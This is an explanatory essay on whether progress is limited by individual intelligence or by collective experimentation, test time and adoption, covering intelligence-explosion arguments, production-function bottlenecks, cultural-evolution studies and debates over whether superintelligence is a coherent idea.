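# Whether intelligence is limited by individual minds or by collective problem-solving and experiment

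## What the dispute is about

Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about what limits a society's ability to solve its problems. Some think the limit is brainpower, so a machine that reasoned far better than any person would speed up science and the economy enormously, perhaps within weeks. Others think a society's achievements depend less on how clever any one mind is than on how many possible solutions people can propose, test in the physical world, share and use. If the second group is right, even a very capable AI might change the world slowly, and superintelligence in a single mind might be a confused idea.

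In drug development, testing an idea can take much longer than coming up with it. Suppose a program designs a promising molecule in three days, and doctors want to know whether patients who take it are more likely to be alive five years later. The trial will take at least five years. Design accounts for only three of the roughly 1,830 days it takes to get an answer, so designing the molecule instantly would save less than 0.2% of the time.

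A better designer could still save a lot of time by reducing the number of tests. If nine candidates in ten fail, and a company tests them one after another, a designer who always chose the right molecule would on average spare the company nine five-year trials, or forty-five years. The designer might also find a blood marker that predicts survival and gives an answer within months. So intelligence can reduce the number of tests and sometimes replace a slow test with a quick one, but it cannot make a five-year survival trial finish in two. Much of the dispute is about how many important problems allow such shortcuts.

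### The intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1966) made the classic argument for the power of individual intelligence. He imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. His argument does not account for how long each new machine would take to build and test.

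Later writers gave the process a timescale. A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within days, weeks or a few months. Superintelligence here means a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) quotes two narrower definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom limits a fast takeoff to minutes, hours or days, while the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky allowed weeks.

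Bostrom (2009) wrote in a short essay, *Superintelligence*, that every invention and theory has had to pass through a human intellect, so human brain power is arguably the "chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilisation. He expected advanced nanotechnology, new medicine and new weapons to follow quickly once a superintelligent machine removed that limit.

Bostrom's 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes its definitions. A speed superintelligence can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly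 qualitatively smarter". Collectives do best on work that splits into parallel parts, while a quality superintelligence could do things that people in practice cannot, much as people do things that other animals cannot. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*, the chapter argues that each form could eventually build the others, so all three could carry out the same tasks.

The scheme includes a collective form of superintelligence, so a very large team of cooperating AI systems would qualify. Showing that human achievement is collective is therefore not enough to refute the idea of superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. It allows that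 the system may consist of millions of interacting copies.

The speed form already contains a small version of the opposing argument. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces a passage from Bostrom's book in which a mind running ten thousand times faster than a brain writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon and watches a dropped teacup drift towards the carpet over several hours. The cup still falls at its normal speed, and a five-year drug trial would seem to the same mind to last fifty thousand years. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, distinguished an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence and pictured minds that live inside a computer and keep accelerating. In Genewein and colleagues' retelling, the only change these minds might notice is that the physical world outside slows down tremendously.

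### Vinding's two models

The writer Magnus Vinding traces much of the disagreement to two meanings of "intelligence". One is individual cognitive capacity, meaning how well a single mind, human or machine, reasons and learns with the information and tools it has. The other is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Sending a spacecraft to the Moon takes excellent reasoning, but also metals, fuel, factories and a large organisation. A society's effective intelligence is its ability to achieve a wide range of goals with all its people, tools, knowledge and institutions.

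Vinding then offers two deliberately crude models of how individual capacity limits growth, and places them at opposite ends of a spectrum.

In the one-bottleneck model (Vinding calls it Model 1), individual cognitive capacity is by far the main limit on economic and technological progress. Once machines surpass people in enough cognitive skills, that limit disappears. The machines then improve themselves, and the economy starts to double in months or weeks. Vinding places Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom close to this model.

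In the many-bottlenecks model (Model 2), human thinking is one important limit, alongside energy, materials, scientific instruments and manufacturing equipment. Each generation of tools helps people make the next, so technology has been gradually improving itself for centuries, across all kinds of tools. Machines that surpass humans at every cognitive skill would relieve only one of these limits, so growth would continue much as before.

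Vinding finds the many-bottlenecks model more plausible, partly on historical grounds. Human brains have not grown over the past 20,000 years, while human achievement has grown enormously, so improvements in tools and culture must account for most of the change. That inference is sound, but it does not show what better brains would have done, because a period in which a factor stayed constant provides no evidence of what changing it would do.

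A second piece of evidence is that world economic growth fell from above 5 percent a year in the 1960s to about 3 percent in the 2010s, even though computers became far better than humans at arithmetic and memory decades ago. Defenders of the one-bottleneck model can answer that arithmetic was never the skill that mattered, and that growth will take off once machines master some critical set of skills, such as strategic planning and programming. Vinding takes this reply seriously but doubts it, because even with better planning, hardware production would still depend on existing hardware.

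As part of the many-bottlenecks model, Vinding expected machines to take many decades or even centuries to overtake the human skills most relevant to growth. By late 2026 AI systems had proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time, and had translated a program of about 500,000 lines from one programming language into another in under two weeks. Genewein and colleagues list both among the tasks that falling costs could put within almost anyone's reach. Mathematics and programming are only two kinds of thinking, but machines are overtaking human skills much faster than Vinding expected. The model could still be right that growth need not follow.

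Vinding also names two people who fit neither model, the economist Robin Hanson and the engineer Eric Drexler. Both doubt that a single self-improving system will set off a growth explosion, but they still think AI is quite likely to bring explosive growth through a broad economy of many AI systems. So a person can believe that problem-solving power lies in collectives and still expect rapid change.

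### The bottleneck argument in five steps

The argument against a sudden transformation comes from several people. François Chollet, an AI researcher, supplied part of it in a 2017 essay on the intelligence explosion. The writer Kevin Kelly supplied another part in his criticism of "thinkism", the belief that thinking alone can solve problems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor added that adoption is slow.

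1. Human achievement is mostly collective. People rely on cumulative culture, the knowledge and technique that generations have built up beyond what any one person could invent. A society's progress therefore depends on its problem-solving bandwidth, meaning how many distinct candidate solutions it can propose, test and share in a given time.
2. A single mind has little room above the best humans. In many tasks the best people already come close to the limit that the available information sets, and some error would remain however well anyone used that information.
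3. New knowledge about the physical world requires physical tests. Each has a test time, and a cleverer experimenter does not shorten it.
4. A discovery matters only once people adopt it. Diffusion, the spread of a working invention into ordinary use, has a pace of its own.
5. Therefore a superintelligent individual is either impossible or slow to matter.

The conclusion uses "or" to join two quite different claims. The strong claim is that a superintelligent individual is impossible, which depends on achievement being collective and on single minds having a low ceiling. The weak claim is that a superintelligent individual could exist but would change the world slowly. This depends only on the claims about test time and adoption, so it could be true even if single minds had unlimited room to improve.

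A single machine that outperformed every person and every team at nearly all cognitive work would refute the strong version but not the weak one. Refuting the weak version would require showing that large changes in the physical world followed soon after the machine appeared.

"Slow" also needs a standard of comparison. An economy that doubles every two months grows sixty-four-fold in a year. One that grows by 30 percent a year takes more than two and a half years to double, which is slow by comparison but still ten times the recent growth rate of the world economy, so a person could accept the weak version and still expect the fastest growth in history.

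Serious proponents of superintelligence accept much of the claim about tests. Genewein and colleagues list real time and physical manipulation among the fundamental limits on any superintelligence. Experiments on organisms, economies or the weather take as long as the processes they study, unless someone can simulate those processes precisely enough, and building things also takes time. They add that it is hard to predict from such limits whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible. The disagreement is about how much these limits would constrain a superintelligence.

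Luuk tried to quantify that with a simulation in which an artificial agent searches for improvements by testing hypotheses, of which only a fraction r are productive. The agent's intelligence, β, is the probability that it picks the best available hypothesis. Otherwise it picks at random, so its chance of a productive choice is β + (1 − β)r. When productive hypotheses are very rare, the speed advantage of one agent over another approaches the ratio of their β values. An agent at 0.9 can therefore be at most nine times as fast as an agent at 0.1, and in the simulations the advantage ranged from 1.8 to 8.9. Test time mattered more. An agent that always chose the best hypothesis finished in 9.4 units of time when each test took one unit, as in software, and in 902 when each took a hundred, as in a laboratory.

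These results follow largely from how Luuk set up the model, in which intelligence is only the ability to rank hypotheses. The agent cannot invent a shorter test, run a hundred tests at once or work out an answer from old data, all of which a defender of the one-bottleneck model would expect a superintelligence to do. The simulation is useful because it makes the claim about test time precise. Luuk grants that this claim largely does not apply to purely digital work.

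### What makes something a bottleneck

Economists have an exact way to say when one input limits another. Let I stand for the amount of thinking that goes into some result and P for the amount of physical work, such as running experiments and building equipment. A standard formula for the output Y is the constant-elasticity production function, which Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use for AI research, with computing power and cognitive labour as the two inputs. For thinking and physical work it reads:

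Y = (a·I^ρ + (1 − a)·P^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on thinking. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If thinking becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to physical work, a cost-minimizing producer will raise the ratio of thinking to physical work by σ percent. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case the scarcer input limits output. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes I^a × P^(1 − a).

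Take equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5. Then ρ is −1, and the formula simplifies to

Y = 1/(0.5/I + 0.5/P)

One unit each of thinking and physical work gives one unit of output. If physical work stays at 1, ten times as much thinking raises output to 1.82, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98. As thinking grows without limit, the term 0.5/I approaches zero and output approaches 1/0.5, or 2, so more intelligence alone can at most double output.

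With an elasticity of 2, ρ is one half and the formula becomes Y = (0.5√I + 0.5√P)². A hundred times as much thinking now gives an output of 30.25, and output has no ceiling. Even with no physical work, output would be a quarter of I.

| Thinking (physical work stays at 1) | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |
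| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |
| Without limit | approaches 2 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

A bottleneck is the input whose scarcity limits the result, so that adding more of the other inputs achieves little. In the example with elasticity 0.5 and a hundred units of thinking, 1 percent more physical work raises output by about 0.99 percent, while 1 percent more thinking raises it by about 0.01 percent. Physical work is the bottleneck here, but it wasn't at the start, when both inputs were 1 and mattered equally. An input can become a bottleneck just because the other has grown.

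The height of the ceiling depends heavily on the exact elasticity, though people who invoke bottlenecks sometimes write as if any value below 1 settled the matter. With equal weights and physical work held at 1, unlimited thinking multiplies output by 2 raised to the power σ/(1 − σ), where σ is the elasticity. That is a gain of 19 percent at an elasticity of 0.2 and a factor of 512 at 0.9. The ceiling also depends on the weights. At an elasticity of 0.5, lowering the weight on physical work from 0.5 to 0.1 would raise the ceiling from 2 to 10.

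The same logic extends to real production, which involves many tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model the economy as a set of tasks with an elasticity of substitution below 1. Each task is then a potential weak link, a necessary step that can hold back total output if it stays slow or scarce. Even infinite output of some tasks leaves total output finite. In their baseline simulation, automation accelerates growth, but output in 2040 is only 4 percent higher than it would have been without the acceleration. They call their numbers very preliminary, partly because they relied on ChatGPT to estimate the share of each industry's work that machines had taken over. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), an essay on that simulation, attributes the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI company leaders largely to the assumption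 about weak links.

The scarce input can be mental work as well as something physical. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, suggest that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Computers invert matrices very quickly, as Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, but people must still decide which matrix to invert. A machine that also made that decision would remove this constraint, so evidence about earlier computers is a poor guide to machines that can do nearly all cognitive work.

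Nobody can derive the elasticity of substitution between thinking and physical work from first principles. Whitfill and Wu give reasons it could be higher or lower in AI research. Careful design and selection can let researchers learn as much from fewer experiments, which raises the elasticity, but ideas eventually need a large and costly trial, which lowers it. The elasticity may well differ between mathematics and medicine. It may also change over time, as better simulations replace some experiments and the remaining ones prove harder to replace.

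Physical work can also grow. In the example with elasticity 0.5, the ceiling is always twice P, so a society that doubles its laboratories, robots and factories also doubles the ceiling. A very capable AI could help build them, and the length of the delay would then depend on how fast they could be built.

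## Whether human problem-solving power lies in individuals or in groups

Vinding's many-bottlenecks model treats human thinking as one of several limits on growth. Chollet went further in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, arguing that most of the thinking happens outside individual brains. Yudkowsky answered him passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded.

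### Chollet's argument

In an interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *François Chollet*, Chollet complains that people who expect an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a property of an isolated brain, like the height of a building. He thinks it arises from a brain, a body and an environment together. A human brain in an octopus's body might never learn to use eight arms. Children who grow up in the wild, without human company, do not acquire language later. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have learned a language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. (His essay also appeals to the no-free-lunch theorem, a result about performance averaged over all possible problems.)

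Chollet argues that the environment, rather than brainpower, is the bottleneck on individual achievement. If brainpower were the limit, people with very high IQs should solve problems that defeat everyone else, and mostly they do not. In the interview, he says Einstein achieved what he did because he was a genius who met a big problem at the right time. Otherwise he might have stayed a patent clerk, and many people alive today may be as able as he was without anyone noticing.

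Chollet argues that civilisation solves the large problems, using billions of brains as well as books, computers and institutions. He compares the mental work of a scientist who makes a breakthrough to that of a single transistor on a chip, because the scientist relies on so many of these resources. The entrepreneur Flo Crivello quotes and disputes this comparison in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas have since extended the collective view to societies of AI agents.

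Like Vinding, Chollet accepts that self-improvement happens but thinks civilisation as a whole has long been doing it. None of the billions of human brains has designed an intelligence greater than its own, and he expects no single AI to do so either. He argues that civilisation's self-improvement does not explode because each advance exposes another bottleneck. As evidence he cites work by the physicist Michael Nielsen, in which experts rated the importance of major discoveries over the past century or more. The rate of important discoveries stayed roughly flat while the resources science consumed grew exponentially.

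Yudkowsky and Crivello both object that world economic output has grown exponentially, but an economy can grow by a steady percentage while the number of important discoveries per decade stays the same. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that recent scientific progress has been linear and blames human bureaucracies, which he would not expect to hamper a single unified agent. Nielsen's flat line for discoveries suggests that adding researchers of ordinary human ability brings diminishing returns, but it is weak evidence about the effect of adding much abler ones, which nobody has yet done.

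Chollet's argument conflates three claims. The first is that culture is necessary, because even the best mind achieves little without inherited knowledge. The second is that differences in individual cognitive capacity explain little of what people achieve. The third is that better brains would add little to what society can do now. The first claim could be true even if the other two were false, just as a car needs fuel but would still go faster with a better engine.

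### What people owe to earlier generations

Luuk uses Archimedes to make the case for culture. Archimedes approximated π, worked out the surface area and volume of the sphere, and came close to integral calculus. Luuk considers him as able as Gauss or Einstein and asks why he did not discover relativity. On an illustrative scale where prehistoric knowledge is step 0 and relativity is step 1,000, Archimedes stood at about 150, Leibniz at 600 and Einstein at 950. Archimedes lacked algebraic notation, calculus, the planetary observations of Brahe and Kepler, and the Michelson–Morley experiment, which found no sign that the Earth's motion affects the measured speed of light.

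Archimedes could not have worked out the result of that experiment by thinking alone. But people did invent notation and calculus by thinking, and a much better mind might have invented them sooner. Luuk also asks why Archimedes did not prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which requires no measurements. Archimedes lacked the next two thousand years of mathematics, which is at least partly a shortage of thinking. Luuk's argument is therefore strongest for empirical science. A modern AI would start with today's knowledge, but Luuk argues that it would still need new experiments to go far beyond it.

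Culture can even produce good designs that nobody understands. Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, gave people a wheel with a sliding weight on each of its four spokes and asked them to make it roll down a track as fast as possible. Each person had five tries and saw the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds. The wheels became faster over chains of five people, but later participants were no better than earlier ones at predicting which of two wheels would be faster. In another version, participants could also pass on a written theory, but this did not speed up the improvement. Most theories covered only one of the two relevant physical effects and discouraged the next person from exploring the other.

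Understanding would still have helped, because a physicist who knew how the wheel's centre of mass and its resistance to turning affect its speed could have picked a good arrangement on the first try. Copying and small changes worked here because each test was quick and cheap. If each test were a five-year drug trial, a chain of five people with five tries each would take 125 years.

Other apes accumulate very little culture, and an experiment with young children suggests one reason. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On physical problems, such as finding hidden rewards and comparing quantities, the children did about as well as the chimpanzees. On social problems, such as copying a solution that someone had demonstrated, the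 children succeeded about 74 percent of the time and the apes about half as often. At that age, children's advantage over apes is mostly in learning from others. This result explains why culture grew so much in humans, but individual brains still matter because the ability to learn from others is a feature of those brains.

### Whether larger groups know more

If groups hold knowledge that no member could reinvent, a group that shrinks or loses contact with others should lose some of it. The best-known possible case is Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) reports that the Tasmanians' toolkit had about 24 items by the time Europeans arrived. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs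 and spear-throwers.

The archaeological record suggests that the Tasmanians lost some techniques. At Rocky Cape, the ratio of stone tools to bone tools rose from three to one 7,000 years ago to fifteen to one 4,000 years ago, after which bone tools disappeared. Fish bones disappeared about 3,800 years ago, and Tasmanians later refused the fish that Europeans offered them. The evidence on fishing is disputable, since one archaeologist thinks the early fish bones came from the guts of seals.

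Henrich explains such losses with a model of copying. In each generation, N learners try to copy the most skilled person. Most of them fall short, typically by an amount α, but their attempts vary, with a spread of β, and now and then a learner surpasses the person they copied. That is more likely when there are more learners. The average change in skill per generation is

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

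where ln N is the natural logarithm of the number of learners. Take a hard skill for which α is seven times β. With 1,000 learners, skill rises by about 0.49β per generation, and with 400 it falls by about 0.43β. The break-even number is about 616. For an easier skill, with α at five times β, 83 learners are enough. A shrinking population can therefore lose complicated techniques while it goes on improving simple ones, which would fit a record of vanished bone tools and slightly better stone tools.

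Although the formula comes from an influential model of collective knowledge, it also implies that better learners can substitute for a much larger population. Because N enters only through its logarithm, doubling the population adds just 0.69β per generation. More accurate copying would reduce α directly, and reducing it from 7β to 5β has the same effect as multiplying the population by 7.4.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute both the model and the facts. They argue that people in small-scale societies learn mainly from their parents. If everyone copied only a parent, or only the most common behaviour, population size would make no systematic difference to skill. A community that lost its best net-makers could also practise more, trade, or eat something else, rather than abandon nets. They say that bone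 points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Making one involved breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface, which is easier than making the woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters that Tasmanians made afterwards.

In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply with evidence that foragers learn first from their parents and later from more successful people. If learners copy the best person only some of the time, and their parents otherwise, skill changes more slowly but the break-even population stays the same. The effect of population size disappears only if nobody ever copies the best person. This largely answers the objection about parents. Henrich and colleagues left the facts about Tasmania to a separate paper, and Vaesen and colleagues have raised serious doubts about those facts.

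Comparisons across societies give mixed results. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd) compared the fishing and other marine foraging tools of ten island societies around the time of early European contact. The number of tool types ranged from 13 on Malekula to 71 in Hawaii, and islands with small populations had less complicated technology. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard and colleagues, 2013) found a similar pattern in 40 small-scale societies that produced their own food. Population size accounted for 27 percent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 percent in the total number of tool parts.

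Surveys of hunter-gatherers, however, have found that environmental risk, such as the danger of running out of food, predicts the complexity of toolkits better than population density does, according to *Expanding the causal menu*. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, and only two supported population size. They add that larger societies have more specialists, who can each spend longer mastering one craft, so a correlation with population size would not show that Henrich's mechanism produced it.

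Defenders of the theory reply that these studies should have counted everyone who shares information, so a small band that regularly meets its neighbours belongs to a large cultural population. Derex and Mesoudi also report in *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures* that several of the negative studies used the same data and should not count as independent tests. These are reasonable defences, but they make the theory harder to test, because nobody knows how many people in prehistoric societies exchanged ideas.

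Laboratory experiments avoid that problem by controlling who learns from whom. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes a 2013 experiment in which Derex and colleagues divided 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. After a demonstration, each student played 15 rounds of a computer game in which he drew an arrowhead (the simpler task) or a fishing net and could learn from others in his group. Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures* reports that only the groups of 8 and 16 improved on the arrowhead and kept up with the demonstrated net. The experiment doesn't support the "not better brains" part of that headline, because it varied the number of brains but not their quality.

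In *Group size and cultural complexity*, Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. Derex (2014) replied in *Derex et al. reply* that Andersson and Read had challenged only one of several effects, the finding that larger groups were better at preserving the complex task. Derex and Mesoudi count five experiments, by four research groups, in which larger groups did better.

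Fay and colleagues (2019) found the opposite in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*. They had people make paper planes after seeing the planes of one, two or four predecessors. Of these three groups, only people who saw one plane improved in flight distance over the generations, and they improved about as much as people who worked alone. Those who saw several planes had better designs available, but an exploratory analysis suggested that the extra planes may have overwhelmed their working memory. If so, individual capacity limited how much these people could gain from a group.

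Too much contact can also hold a group back. In an experiment that Derex and Mesoudi review, participants could improve a design step by step or combine designs that had developed separately. Members of highly connected groups tended to converge on similar solutions, so they had less to combine and innovated more slowly than less connected groups. A group's capacity to solve problems depends on how many different solutions its members try, so adding people who all try the same one does little to increase it.

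The claim that culture is necessary holds whichever side is right about population size. Both sides accept that people inherit techniques they could not have invented alone. They disagree about whether the number of people determines how much a society accumulates.

### What individual brains contribute

Yudkowsky's main reply to Chollet is a comparison with chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also depend on their bodies and surroundings, but humans still became far more capable than they are. We can't infer from the smartest chimpanzees' failure to build rockets that no human could walk on the Moon. Yudkowsky says that anyone who argues that no mind could greatly surpass the best humans must explain why the same reasoning would not have ruled out humans surpassing chimpanzees.

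Neither Chollet's feral children, who have human brains but no human culture, nor chimpanzees raised in human homes learn to speak. The chimpanzees' failure despite their human surroundings is enough to reject the claim that brains are unimportant.

It is harder to infer from chimpanzees what brains better than ours would do. Part of the huge gap between humans and chimpanzees may exist because humans became able to learn from others well enough to accumulate knowledge, a threshold that a species can cross only once.

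Differences among people provide more direct evidence. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed the careers of people who had competed on national teams as teenagers in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Even among people this talented, ability and environment both made a difference. Each extra point, out of a possible 42, was associated with 2.6 percent more mathematics publications and 4.5 percent more citations later in life. Competitors from poorer countries published about a third less than competitors from rich countries with the same scores.

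Long-term studies of gifted children support the same conclusion. In *Who Rises to the Top?*, Kell, Lubinski and Benbow (2013) reported on 320 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning before the age of 13. Of these, 44 percent had a doctorate by the age of 38, compared with about 2 percent of the American population. Related studies found that even within the top 1 percent, children with higher scores later earned more patents and published more research. High scores also bring encouragement, special courses and places at good universities, so ability may not explain the whole difference. But scores within the top 1 percent predict a good deal, and they should predict very little if the brain were no longer the bottleneck for very clever people.

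Crivello uses Chollet's example of the patent clerk to reach the opposite conclusion. In 1905 many physicists had university posts, better access to the literature and more colleagues to talk to than Einstein, yet Einstein discovered special relativity. Crivello infers that civilisation advances about as fast as its fastest member, because once one person reaches a new idea, everyone can use it. However, Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had already worked out much of the mathematics, so physicists might soon have arrived at the theory without Einstein. Even if he was far better than his colleagues, he may have brought the discovery forward by only a few years.

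In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won a single online game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves in a forum under the guidance of four chess masters. Yudkowsky concludes that human brains combine inefficiently because speech carries so little information between them. One game is weak evidence for that, and Kasparov himself had learned from centuries of recorded chess. The game is still a counterexample to the idea that a large enough group always beats an individual.

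Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go without drawing on human culture. It started with only the rules, and after three days of playing against itself it was far better than any human. Yudkowsky uses this against the assumption that a single agent cannot get much further on a problem than human civilisation has. But AlphaGo Zero still needed experience, and it played nearly five million games in those three days. It could replace inherited knowledge with its own trials only because a computer can play and score a game of Go very quickly. Medical trials cannot be run that quickly, so no program can replace medical knowledge in the same way.

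### Whether better brains would add much

Chollet infers from the lives of the most gifted people that a superhuman brain would not achieve much more than they did. Yudkowsky answers that human brains are too similar to support this inference. If a new mental ability needed ten genetic parts, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to build up the ability. Complex mental machinery must therefore be nearly universal among humans. The mathematician John von Neumann had the same kind of brain as everyone else, so his career cannot show what a brain a hundred times larger and a million times faster would do. This is a good objection to Chollet's inference, but it does not estimate what such a brain would achieve.

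The studies of talented people are similarly limited because they cover only the human range of ability. They also measure what a person achieves, which can exceed what society gains. If a better mathematician proves a theorem that someone else would have proved a year later, society gets the theorem only a year sooner, even though the mathematician gets a publication.

One way to test Chollet's claim that the environment is the bottleneck is to look for gains from extra ability in an unchanged environment. Modern mathematics is a better test of the present than Archimedes, who had so little knowledge available to him. Olympiad competitors with higher scores produced more mathematics with much the same literature, and the AI systems that settled the forced Navier–Stokes question in 2026 could build on work that was open to every mathematician. Additional thinking, by one mind or many, can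 evidently still achieve a lot in mathematics within the existing culture. This is less certain in the empirical sciences, where researchers may lack measurements as well as ideas.

Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who could think a thousand times faster, and who had computers to work with but could not run new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that AI research might progress 50 times faster, whereas giving today's researchers computers a thousand times faster would speed it up at most fivefold. On these guesses, other bottlenecks would cancel 95 percent of the increase in thinking speed, yet a decade of progress would still take only about ten weeks. Chollet's claim that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process" would be right only if thinking a thousand times faster made hardly any difference to researchers' progress.

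## Whether a superintelligent individual is a coherent idea

Yudkowsky's researchers who think a thousand times faster are easy to define, since they do the same work in less time. "Far more intelligent than any human" is vaguer, and some critics think it has no definite meaning. If they are right, it makes no sense to ask how quickly a machine that fits this description would change the world.

### The many dimensions of intelligence

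In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), Kelly calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept, because intelligence consists of many different abilities. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a pocket calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic. Kelly doubts anyone could rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. He expects AI to produce many new kinds of mind, each better than people at some things and worse at others. Narayanan and Kapoor agree in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that intelligence is ill-defined, especially in comparisons between species, and that a one-dimensional scale cannot measure it.

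IQ cannot serve as a scale for superintelligence because, as Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence*, an IQ score only compares a person with a population. On the common scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, only about one person in 75 billion would have an IQ above 200, so an IQ of 1,000 has no meaning.

But some comparisons do not need a single scale. One mind dominates another if it does at least as well at every task and better at some. Suppose Ann scores 9 in chemistry and 4 in law, Ben scores 5 and 8, and a machine scores 10 in both. Whether Ann is more capable than Ben depends on how much law matters relative to chemistry. The machine is more capable than both however the two subjects are weighted, and the same would be true with a thousand subjects if it scored highest in each.

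Strict dominance, meaning superiority at every cognitive task, is too demanding a standard. Squirrels are better than humans at finding buried acorns, but few people would hesitate to call humans more intelligent. The usual definition of superintelligence allows such exceptions by requiring superiority in *nearly* all cognitive work. This makes the definition vague, because someone has to decide which exceptions matter. But AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues, in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, that a vague term can still have clear cases. Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, even though there may be no answer to whether he was smarter than Einstein.

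*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), an April Fools' Day parody recommended in the same essay, offers seven "proofs" that no machine can ever be larger than a human. One is that "human-level largeness" is meaningless because it could refer to height, weight, volume or even the logarithm of girth times the square of height, and any machine will supposedly be larger than people on some of these measures and smaller on others. But a jumbo jet is plainly larger than a person, so the parody shows that having many dimensions does not by itself make two things incomparable.

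Intelligence may differ from size in some ways. A jet can be long, wide and heavy all at once, but Kelly thinks minds face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything, like a Swiss army knife, will do nothing as well as a specialist. He compares AI to industrial machinery. Machines as a class far surpass human bodies, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

Trade-offs limit what a mind can do with a given amount of resources, but a machine may have far more resources than a brain. Suppose a person divides 100 units of mental resources equally among ten skills, and a machine divides 2,000 units among the same ten. The machine has 200 units for each skill and the person has 10, so if both use them equally well, the machine is better at all ten. It would even beat a human specialist who devoted all 100 units to one skill, though it would lose to a machine that devoted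 all 2,000 to that skill. Trade-offs are therefore a reason to expect specialised machines to beat general ones, but not a reason to expect people to remain better than general machines at some skills. Whether anyone can build a machine with that many more resources is an engineering question.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In a 2017 essay, quoted in Yudkowsky's MIRI reply, Chollet uses the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to the theorem, no problem-solving method can beat random chance across all possible problems. Chollet concludes that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem.

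The theorem is about searching. A search problem is a function f that gives a value to each of a set of options. A search method tries the options one at a time, never repeating one, and can use the values it has found to decide what to try next. Let d be a list of the values found in the first m tries. For any two methods A and B,

Σ P(d | f, m, A) = Σ P(d | f, m, B)

where each sum runs over every possible function f. If all functions are equally likely, every method therefore has the same chance of finding any given list of values, and the same average performance on any score that depends on those values.

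For example, if three closed boxes each either hold a prize or are empty, there are eight possible arrangements. If all eight are equally likely, opening one box reveals nothing about the other two, each of which still has a 50 percent chance of holding a prize. Reasoning about which box to open next therefore doesn't help. Every method finds a prize within two tries in six of the eight arrangements.

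A single regularity can make one method better than another. Suppose the boxes stand in a row and no empty box is to the right of a prize. Only four arrangements are then possible: no prizes, a prize on the right, prizes in the middle and on the right, and prizes in all three. If these are equally likely, someone who opens the right-hand box first finds a prize immediately in three cases out of four, compared with one in four for someone who starts on the left.

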